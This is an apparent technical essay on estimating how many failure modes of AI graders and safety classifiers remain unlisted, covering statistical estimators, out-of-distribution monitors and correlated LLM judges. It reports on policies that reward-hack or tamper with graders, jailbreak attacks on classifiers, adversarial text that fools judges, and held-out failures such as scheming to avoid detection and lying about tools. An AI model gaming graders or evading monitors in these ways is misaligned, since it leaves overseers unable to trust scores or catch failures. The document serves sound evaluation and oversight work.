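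The remaining 96% is a share of failures, not of kinds of failure. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates the total number of kinds by dividing the number seen by this share, which here gives 24 / 0.96 = 25. The estimate is accurate only if all kinds are about equally common. A grader's kinds of failure rarely are, so 25 is probably too low.

The 4% is also uncertain. A common approximation puts the true figure between about 0 and 8%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a more rigorous guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, that holds for any mix of kinds. With 200 failures and 95% confidence, it allows an error of up to 36 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that to 2 points would take about 64,000 failures.

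A list can cover most of a grader's errors and still miss many. If the grader gets 5% of outputs wrong and 4% of those errors are of unlisted kinds, then it makes an unlisted kind of error on 0.2% of all outputs, or 2,000 in every million.

### How many kinds are missing

Ecologists have the same problem when they survey a forest and see some species only once. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao uses the kinds seen once (f₁) and twice (f₂) to estimate the smallest plausible total:

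total kinds ≥ kinds seen + f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 24 + 64 / 8 = 32

The team should therefore expect at least eight more kinds of failure, which together cause about 4% of wrong verdicts. The true number could be much higher, because a thousand further kinds, each causing one wrong verdict in a million, would together cause only 0.1% of wrong verdicts and would probably not appear in a sample of 200. Whether such rare kinds matter depends on how serious they are.

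*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these estimators to software testing by treating each test input as an animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer based new inputs on earlier ones, which breaks the usual rule of random sampling. This is encouraging for teams that fuzz a grader, but the programs stayed the same throughout, and the estimates cover only behaviour the fuzzer could reach.

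Both estimates depend on how the team groups failures into kinds. If a coder decides that two of the failures seen once are the same kind, the sample has 23 kinds, with six seen once and five seen twice. Chao's bound then falls from 32 to about 27, and the Good–Turing figure falls from 4% to 3%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies both formulas to rubric items, grouped by the words they share. With narrow groups, nearly every item was its own kind, and the estimated chance of a new kind stayed close to 100%. A team can show how much its own result depends on grouping by giving both estimates for a broader and a narrower grouping.

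### Comparing two teams' lists

Two teams can also search separately and compare what they find. Suppose one lists 20 failures and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it also found half of all the failures there are, its 15 imply a total of 30:

total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about five are missing. With lists this short, the range for the total is wide, from the 25 already found to about 36.

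This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing them. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for software security, the Lincoln index. Reviewers list the flaws they find in a program but leave them unfixed, and a second team then looks for flaws without seeing the list.

The result is right only if a failure found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the other team. But some failures are easier to find than others. *STAR* (2024) describes a way of directing red-teamers, people who try to provoke harmful outputs, and warns that without direction they drift towards familiar weaknesses. Adding more red-teamers therefore does not guarantee wider coverage.

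If the ten shared entries are obvious failures that any team would find, the remaining entries are obscure failures, ten on one list and five on the other, with none in common. Applied to the obscure failures alone, the formula divides by zero. A corrected version, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, gives 65 obscure failures and 75 in all. The same two lists are therefore compatible with 5 missing failures or 50. The risk of underestimating the number missing is greatest when both teams use the same language model to search or start from the same published list.

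### What a test without failures shows

If a team tests a grader on one kind of output and finds no wrong verdicts in 300 independent trials, it can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For n trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and gives 299 as the exact number of trials for a 1% rate.

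Measuring rare failures takes far more trials. A team needs about 30,000 reference judgments to bound a failure rate at one in 10,000, which takes 1,000 hours at two minutes per judgment.

Kaur objects to the view that clean safety tests are nearly worthless, and calculates when they are informative. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3.

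A better-aimed search can provide the same evidence with much less testing. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failure of that procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a rate of 0.1%. A team looking for a grader's faults would have to measure both success rates for its own search, for example by running it on copies of the grader with and without a planted fault.

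Trials that resemble each other also count for less. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which checker failures on eight responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. If 304 clean trials came from 38 questions with eight responses each, a standard correction gives

304 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 65

independent trials. The bound on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 4.6%.

Barnett and Thiergart are much more pessimistic than Kaur in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They argue that failing to find a capability is weak evidence that a model lacks it, because a better method may bring it out. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the examples of a common type of software flaw. With new supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

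The two arguments are compatible. A test that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. A more skilful search could still find failures, and training a policy against a grader can amount to such a search.

### No attempts found in 208 runs

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) had to judge how much they could conclude from a clean record in *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft. Programs grade the results on hidden cases. Each of 14 models tried every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 runs. Language models read every run for attempts to gain score without doing the engineering, and people checked each finding that the team counted.

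The review found attempts in 38 runs (1.3%). Human checks removed false alarms but couldn't recover attempts that the first readers had missed. HackDetect missed 9 of 38 copied solutions. If the first readers missed the same share of attempts, the true number would be about 50.

The count also depends on the definition. Cole and colleagues left out 11 borderline cases, such as running measurements through an edited copy of a checker. Including them would give 49 runs (1.7%). If the team had instead left out the ten runs that copied shapes from published examples, which it calls the least clear-cut kind, the count would be 28 (1.0%). The team lists the counted and borderline cases in its released data, so readers can apply their own definition and see how many kinds of attempt occurred only once.

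DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had no counted attempts in its 208 runs. If those runs were independent, we could be 95% confident that its true attempt rate is below about 1.4%. But attempts can cluster by task, and seven of the eleven by Google's Gemini 4 Argon were on the same task. If all eight runs on a task behaved alike, there would be only 26 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 11%. Cole and colleagues warn that "zero observed attempts does not establish absence of exploit behavior".

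### Looking for errors that the list doesn't explain

Another approach is to check whether the conditions on the list account for the errors that occurred. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) do this in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* for a laser-based system that detects other vehicles and sometimes misses one.

1. Experts list the known triggering conditions and draw how they affect one another. Weather, for example, affects the state of the road, which affects reflections, which can hide a vehicle. The diagram is a Bayesian network, which has a table of probabilities for each condition given its causes.
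2. A program fills in the tables from 80% of the recorded data.
3. For each vehicle in the other 20%, the program looks up how probable the result was under the known conditions. A result is surprising if at most 5% of the results in the first part of the data were as improbable.
4. If more than 5% of the results in a scene are surprising, experts examine the scene. They either suggest a missing condition or put the result down to chance.
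5. The team adds a suggested condition to the network and repeats the test. If fewer scenes stand out, the condition probably belongs on the list, although the experts make the final decision.

On average, the test picked out 3.7% of the scenes, few enough for people to examine. For missed vehicles, the experts looked at 62 scenes and suggested at least one new condition in 33 of them. They then tested three of the suggestions.

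| Suggested condition | Change in the number of unexplained scenes | Experts' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Motorway or urban road | −4.2% | Undecided |
| Whether the vehicle is parked, stopped or moving | +29.0% | Rejected |

The experts left the type of road undecided because only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from urban roads. In eight scenes, they blamed an error in the reference labels, not the detector. Such label errors are also a common explanation for a grader's apparent mistakes.

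The experts found no new condition in the other 29 scenes. The 33 explained scenes contain 90 sightings of ten possible causes, and only one of those causes appears just once. Based on these scenes alone, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new cause is about 1%. But if each of the 29 unexplained scenes had a different unknown cause, the estimate would be 30 out of 119, or 25%. Some of the 29 were probably due to chance, as the experts assumed, though Adee and colleagues say that this doesn't rule out an unlisted condition. Leaving "unclear" cases out of the count can make a list look far more complete than it is.

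The same method could work for a grader. Suppose the known conditions for the invented medical grader predict that it will misjudge 4% of short English answers in prose. In a batch of 50 such answers about children's doses, it misjudges nine instead of the predicted two. If the 4% rate were correct, nine or more errors would occur in only about one batch in 7,000, so a clinician should read the answers. The list may lack an entry for doses that depend on body weight.

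However, a low number of unexplained scenes doesn't show that the list is complete. Adee and colleagues split their recordings at random, so the two parts resembled each other, and no test could reveal a condition missing from both. They also note that traffic density might stand in for some other cause that nobody recorded. In a doctoral thesis that builds on this work, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) distinguishes uncertainty about known conditions from complete ignorance of a condition. Adee writes that such ignorance "can never be completely disregarded" for a vehicle in a changing environment.

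### Why graders break the assumptions

All these estimates rely on conditions that ecologists can often arrange but that rarely last for a grader.

| Assumption | When the policy adapts | When a new model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Stable sampling: later outputs come from the same mix | The policy produces more of whatever the grader wrongly rewards | The model writes in formats that the sample didn't include |
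| Independent listers: one team's finds don't affect the other's | Both teams see the policy's most frequent tricks | Both teams may use the new model to search |
| Fixed categories: a kind means the same throughout | Responses combine several old failures | Coders stretch old categories to fit new cases |
| Detectable failures: the reference judgment exposes them | The policy learns errors that the reference also accepts | The model's mistakes may be harder to spot |

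Unstable sampling is most harmful in training. A kind of failure that causes one in 1,000 wrong verdicts would be missing from a sample of 200 wrong verdicts about 82% of the time. Good–Turing rightly gives it little weight because it is rare. But if the policy can produce it and earns reward for it, it may become the most common failure within a few hundred steps. An estimate based on samples from the earlier policy is then useless for the trained one.

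The security industry has a milder version of this problem. *Vulnerability Forecasting* notes that the Lincoln index estimates how many flaws remain in a program that isn't changing, and may have little value when developers rewrite the code quickly. During training, a grader's code can stay the same while the outputs change.

Undetectable failures make the list look more complete than it is. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies trained against LLM judges that reasoned before scoring learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used as the reference. The policies' win rate on a creative-writing benchmark reached 89.6%. Anyone who used that reference to count failures would have recorded fewer of them as the problem grew. Graders also tend to catch fewer wrong answers as the models they grade improve, and a reference that is itself a model may miss more of them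 too.

### Whether the kinds of failure stay the same

A defender of such lists could reply that policies will always find new phrases that fool graders, but that these phrases may all work for a few familiar reasons. Scale AI's taxonomy supports this, since the mix of rubric failures hardly varied across two graders, two domains and different stages of training.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers searched for short pieces of text that make an LLM judge accept a response with no real answer, then trained the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight of the training collapses that the unprotected judge had caused. But when the researchers searched again, they found new text that the protected judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. These were new instances of the same kind of failure. A team with "accepts meaningless text" on its list would have known what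 to look for, but the entry alone would not have fixed the grader.

The reply is most plausible for answer checkers and test suites, whose code stays fixed while the outputs change. A new LLM judge may have weaknesses that Scale AI's two graders didn't.

One way to test whether the kinds of failure are stable is to freeze the 24 categories, sample failures from a later policy, and have coders sort them without knowing which policy they came from. If the kinds are stable, about 4% of the failures should fit none of the categories, or 8% at the upper end of the estimate. If 20 out of 100 fit none, chance would be a poor explanation, because even at a rate of 8% the probability of getting that many or more is below one in 1,000.

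New failures might also fit an old category without being caught by the old repairs. Suppose a grader gave credit to answers that mentioned the dose without stating it. The team fixed this by requiring a number, and the policy now writes a number that refers to something else. Coders may file both failures under the same name. If the tests and repairs for a category keep missing its new members, the category is stable in name only and doesn't protect the team.

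How well a list covers new failures also depends on how much new inputs differ from old ones. In a similar test on engineering solutions, Cole and colleagues found that models scored 10.6 points lower on hidden cases than on provided ones when both came from the same source, and 23.8 points lower when the hidden cases differed by design. Telling models to check their work more carefully against the provided cases did not help. The experiment didn't test graders, but a team that keeps retesting its grader on the same collection of failures runs the same risk of missing new ones.

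### What an auditor should ask to see

The reporting protocol that Gupta and Joshi propose is a good starting point. Besides the grader's version, settings and error rates on the policy's own outputs, it covers:

- the share of outputs that the grader can process and the share that get no valid verdict
- separate tests for false acceptance and false rejection, and whether the errors are random or systematic
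- deliberate attacks on any grader that is itself a model
- a trusted score alongside the training reward, for both the final and the best version of the policy
- results for more than one family of models, with repeated runs and a breakdown by category
- checked reference labels, and the release of the verdicts and code

They ask for error rates from the start and end of training, but a sample from the middle is useful too. In one study they cite, a policy's early attempts to tamper with its grader failed and tapered off, but later attempts succeeded. A sample taken during the lull would have shown no tampering, which would have been misleading.

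Gupta and Joshi designed the protocol to make training studies comparable, and a developer could follow it without giving any evidence that its list of failures is complete. An auditor should therefore also ask for:

- the number of failures of each kind, including those seen once or twice and those that nobody could explain
- how the team drew the sample, and how many of the outputs were ones that the grader had passed
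- the category definitions, the date when the team fixed them and how often independent coders agreed
- each team's list before anyone merged them, with the tools, models and published lists that the teams shared
- the share of planted faults that each search found, and how much effort went into it
- for any result of zero, the number of independent trials and the failure rate that they rule out
- borderline cases that the team decided not to count
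- the policy and grader versions behind each estimate, and the changes that would make the team repeat it

The verdicts are the most valuable item to release, because they let an auditor redraw the categories and recalculate the estimates. If a developer will not release them, an auditor needs at least the number of failures of each kind to check a claim that few kinds remain unseen.

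## Handling inputs the list did not anticipate

A completeness estimate applies only to the kinds of output that the team sampled. Safety tests often include other kinds, because attackers deliberately produce strange text and each new model writes differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety classifiers under these conditions and found that they did little better than guessing.

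### Checked classifiers on unfamiliar outputs

The researchers used five attack methods to put 100 harmful requests to four open models, and people labelled 6,642 of the answers. Ratings ran from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would never work could still be rated harmful.

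These answers differ in three ways from those on which developers usually check a classifier:

- Attack shift: an attack can distort the model's answer, so that it no longer resembles the harmful text in the classifier's training data.
- Model shift: a classifier checked on one model's answers has to judge another model's style.
- Data shift: some subjects are harder to judge, such as subtle propaganda compared with explicit violence.

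Rewriting answers as stories had already misled some classifiers, but here all three changes could occur together. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%, the paper reports the average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The effects were hard to predict. On requests without any attack, one classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold for a harmful verdict didn't help much, because the scores barely separated harmful answers from harmless ones.

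The near-chance result applies only to suspicious answers. To save labelling time, the researchers first ran another classifier and kept only what it flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The four classifiers would have scored higher with those included. Nor can the study reveal how many harmful answers the first classifier missed. According to the paper's counts, people rated 5,205 of the flagged answers harmless, so 78% of the flags were wrong. (The paper attaches that percentage to the harmful answers, which doesn't fit its own counts.)

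Wrong flags can change which attack looks most effective. An attack that generates many answers gives the classifier many chances to flag a harmless one, and a single flag usually counts as a success. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of flags that were right. If the reported success rate is 80% and half the flags are right, the corrected rate is 40%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. The correction requires new human labels for each attack and model, because the share of correct flags varies between them.

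### How MOOD tests for unforeseen failures

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much a conversation differs from the training data, so it might catch a failure that a safety classifier was not trained to recognise. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MOOD to test this.

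Existing classifiers were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Any that researchers found would probably be added to the training data for the next version. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on 85,164 labelled conversations, leaving out seven known kinds of failure. The original training data for the underlying language models may have described some of these failures, but the team argues that a classifier learns what to call unsafe mostly from later training.

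Each classifier's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations similar to its training data, about 22 of 2,160. Each classifier was then scored on recall, the share of harmful conversations it caught. Without a fixed rate of wrongly flagged safe conversations, a classifier could get perfect recall by flagging everything.

### Two detectors

The perplexity detector is a language model trained on safe conversations. It measures how well the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. The usual formula is

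perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Less predictable text scores higher.

Averaging can hide a short anomaly. If five tokens in a hundred had a probability of only 1/400 and the rest stayed at 1/4, perplexity would rise from 4 to about 5. Feng and colleagues found this problem in conversations where the assistant lied about using a tool, because only a few tokens were unusual. Extreme flattery was easier to detect because it ran through the whole answer.

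The other detector uses the classifier's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. It records their average and spread over safe training conversations, then calculates how far a new conversation is from that average:

Mahalanobis distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations for the new conversation, μ is the average list, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The formula measures distance relative to normal variation. A gap of 5 counts as 0.5 in a direction where safe conversations typically vary by 10, but as 5 where they typically vary by 1.

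The team added a multiple of the detector's score to the classifier's score. They chose the largest multiple that didn't reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations, and didn't use the seven held-out kinds to choose it.

### Most unforeseen failures still got through

The table gives recall for a classifier based on Gemma 2 9B. The average for the seven kinds is a new calculation from the published results.

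| Test set | Classifier alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| False claims about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
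| **Average of the seven held-out kinds** | **31.3%** | **39.2%** |
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| **Published average** | **38.8%** | **45.7%** |

The abstract reports that using both detectors raised recall from 39% to 45%. The main results give 45.7%, while an appendix gives 44.8% for what appears to be the same combination. These averages include the familiar kinds of harm, which the classifier already caught about 91% of the time. For the seven held-out kinds alone, the gain is slightly larger, at 7.9 points, but recall is lower. Even with both detectors, the system missed about 61% of these failures on average and nearly all those involving tools or insecure code.

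Feng and colleagues also claim that adding detectors improves recall more than using a classifier 20 times as large. This holds for the Qwen2.5 models, where the published average was 36.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version with both detectors and 36.0% for the 32-billion version alone. It doesn't hold for Gemma, where the 2-billion version with both detectors reached 34.8% and the 27-billion version alone reached 40.4%. The team suspects it didn't train the largest Gemma model well, which would make this a poor test of size but would also make the large model's lead more impressive.

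### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

To see how often the detectors flagged harmless but unfamiliar inputs, the team translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. Adding the perplexity detector raised the flagged share to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis detector instead raised it to 98.4%. The 1% false rejection rate therefore applied only to familiar conversations. A service using the Mahalanobis detector would have blocked or delayed almost every safe conversation in Swahili.

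Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data cut the rate to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. The repair is easy once someone has noticed the problem. However, MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so its recall figure doesn't measure whether the detector now misses them. A team that makes this repair should also test the detector on harmful examples in the same language.

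Adding more kinds of failure to the training data is another possible remedy. Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 2B classifier on six of the seven kinds and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six classifiers that had each learned only one extra kind, counting a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single classifier caught 70.2% of scheming, compared with 36.1% for the six together. But it did slightly worse on jailbreaks (44.1% against 46.3%) and caught only 0.3% of insecure code. The comparison favours the six, since each could flag a different 1% of safe conversations. Even so, training on more kinds of failure clearly helped the classifier catch some unlisted kinds, though it hardly helped with others.

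### Adding more graders

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that extra safeguards help only if they fail in different circumstances. A second or third grader might therefore catch what the first one misses if it fails on different inputs, but running the same grader twice may not help. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures always coincided.

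Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe and find that those in common use share many failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, so it doesn't establish how often graders fail together. The arithmetic still applies to graders, and several studies have measured how much their failures overlap.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is the source of the finding, mentioned earlier, that nine judges carry about as much information as two. The nine came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli calculated the number of effective votes as

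effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, as the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason before answering slightly increased the correlation.

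Some of the pairs were ambiguous, and a judge could reasonably disagree with the majority of people on them. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. It had 1.99 on RewardBench, where the judges chose between two answers.

Newer models are more accurate but may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three judges' votes were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes.

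A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, apart from a negligible 0.2-point lead on one dataset, but a team needs reference judgments to identify that member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations together provided about 2.6 effective votes and still outperformed every individual judge.

A more independent panel can also be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, which raised the effective number of independent votes on RewardBench from 1.88 to 3.83. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a dataset of safety preferences, the mixed panel beat that smaller panel, 71.3% to 68.0%. A team has to compare panels on its own cases to know whether adding weaker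 judges will help.

Agreement among classifiers is particularly poor evidence that they are right when the inputs are unfamiliar. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the classifiers agreed almost unanimously about the answers to some requests but were consistently wrong. MOOD included a panel of five classifiers trained on the same data and used the highest of their scores to decide the verdict. The panel caught an average of 29.5% of the held-out failures, slightly fewer than a single classifier, because the five gave such similar scores.

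Disagreement within a panel is a more useful signal. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of its unanimous decisions and 63.1% of its split ones, so a team could send the split decisions for review. The team would still have to check a sample of the unanimous ones.

### Limiting a bias without naming it

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, try to limit how far a bias can move a judge's scores without identifying its cause. Their method, average bias-boundedness, goes through four steps:

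1. The judge scores a batch of answers.
2. A program makes edits that shouldn't affect the scores, such as changes of format, and the judge scores the edited batches. The root-mean-square change, Δ, measures the judge's sensitivity.
3. If Δ is too large, the program moves every score closer to a central value, which makes all the differences smaller.
4. The program adds a limited amount of random noise to the scores.

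The result carries this guarantee:

P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

D is the original batch, D′ is the batch after a random edit to one answer, and M gives the adjusted scores. The guarantee is that the edit and the noise together have at most a probability δ of moving the scores by more than the tolerance τ. In the published version, τ must exceed Δ × √(2/δ), where Δ is the typical change. For δ = 0.01, τ must be more than 14 times Δ, so a sensitive judge's scores have to be shrunk a lot.

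Feuer and colleagues tested four LLM judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings, so some rankings barely changed while others were substantially reordered. Most combinations of judge and bias stayed above 80%. The strength of the resulting guarantee is unclear because the paper gives τ as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in another.

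A high correlation with the original rankings is also not evidence of accuracy, since those rankings contained the bias. Suppose a judge gives a wordy answer 8 and a better, shorter one 6. Moving both scores halfway toward a central score of 5 gives 6.5 and 5.5, so the worse answer still scores higher. The noise may occasionally reverse the order, but it could do the same to a correct ranking. Shrinking helps when someone acts on the size of a score or treats small gaps as ties. It would do little in training with GRPO, which usually divides rewards by their spread and so cancels the shrinking.

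The method covers only bias that a team can measure, which is its main limit for unforeseen inputs. The guarantee applies to one batch and one way of generating edits. It covers an unknown bias only if that bias has no larger an effect than those already measured, and nobody can check this for a bias they haven't found. For example, a team that had tested formatting and tone would have no assurance about invented quotations. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that missing a larger source of bias would make the guarantee misleading.

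### What to do when the grader may be wrong

When a detector flags an input or the judges disagree, the team can have the grader abstain. Feuer and colleagues describe Trust or Escalate, a method in which a judge estimates its confidence by answering from several simulated points of view. If its confidence is low, it abstains or passes the case to a stronger model. The method guarantees a chosen rate of agreement with people on the cases it does judge, but it needs human labels to set the confidence threshold. That guarantee does not extend to inputs unlike the labelled ones, and a judge that is confidently wrong will not abstain.

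When a live filter abstains, the system still has to show the answer or withhold it. If it shows every answer on which the filter abstains, attackers can get harmful answers through by causing abstentions. If it withholds them, people with unusual but harmless requests get no answer.

Sending uncertain cases to a person gives the team a reference judgment, but the queue can grow quickly. Suppose a service handles 100,000 harmless conversations a day and flags 1% of them. Reviewing those 1,000 conversations at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. If 2% of the conversations were in Swahili and the system flagged 98.4% of those, the rate in MOOD, the queue would almost triple.

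In training, the team can withhold the reward when the grader can't assess a response, but has to decide whether to score that response zero or leave it out. Suppose a policy gives four responses to a question, of which one is correct, two are wrong and one is ungraded. If the program records the ungraded response as zero, GRPO penalises it as much as the wrong ones, and the policy learns to avoid unusual answers, including good ones. Leaving the response out avoids that penalty, but the policy then does better by giving an answer the grader can't assess than by giving a wrong one, and may drift towards such answers. The team should therefore track the ungraded share throughout training and stop to investigate if it rises.

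On a benchmark, the simplest option is to report the case as ungraded. If a grader assesses 900 of 1,000 answers and passes 720, the model's accuracy on the graded answers is 80%. Its accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 72% to 82%, depending on the missing verdicts. Reporting this range is honest, but the range may be too wide to separate two models. Anyone who publishes only the 80% is assuming that the ungraded answers were about as good as the rest, which is doubtful if the questions that were hard to grade were also hard for the model.

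### Returning cases to the list

Flagged cases improve the list only if someone records why the grader had trouble. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three situations, using the example of a car that reads European road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the system's intended use. A rare European sign is within that use but appears in too few training images. The model may also fail to learn another European sign because of how it was trained.

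How a team should repair a grader depends on why an input is a problem. If a medical grader is meant for English answers and receives one in Spanish, the team can refuse Spanish answers or extend the grader's intended use to include them and test it on them. If the answer is an English table of a kind missing from the training data, the team needs to add examples of that kind. If the grader has already seen many similar tables and still misreads them, more examples may not help, and the team may have to change the model or the rubric.

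For each reviewed case, the team should record the reference judgment, the grader version, the verdict it gave or would have given, and the suspected triggering condition. The team should list the condition as unresolved until a paired test confirms or rejects it. It should record harmless cases too, because they show where the detector is too sensitive. It can add some of them to the detector's training data, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili, but should hold others back so that it has fresh cases for testing the repair.

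The review queue contains only inputs that a detector or a disagreement flagged, so the team also needs to sample conversations that passed without a flag. When the sample contains a failure, the team needs to record both a possible new entry for the grader and a blind spot in the detector that missed it.
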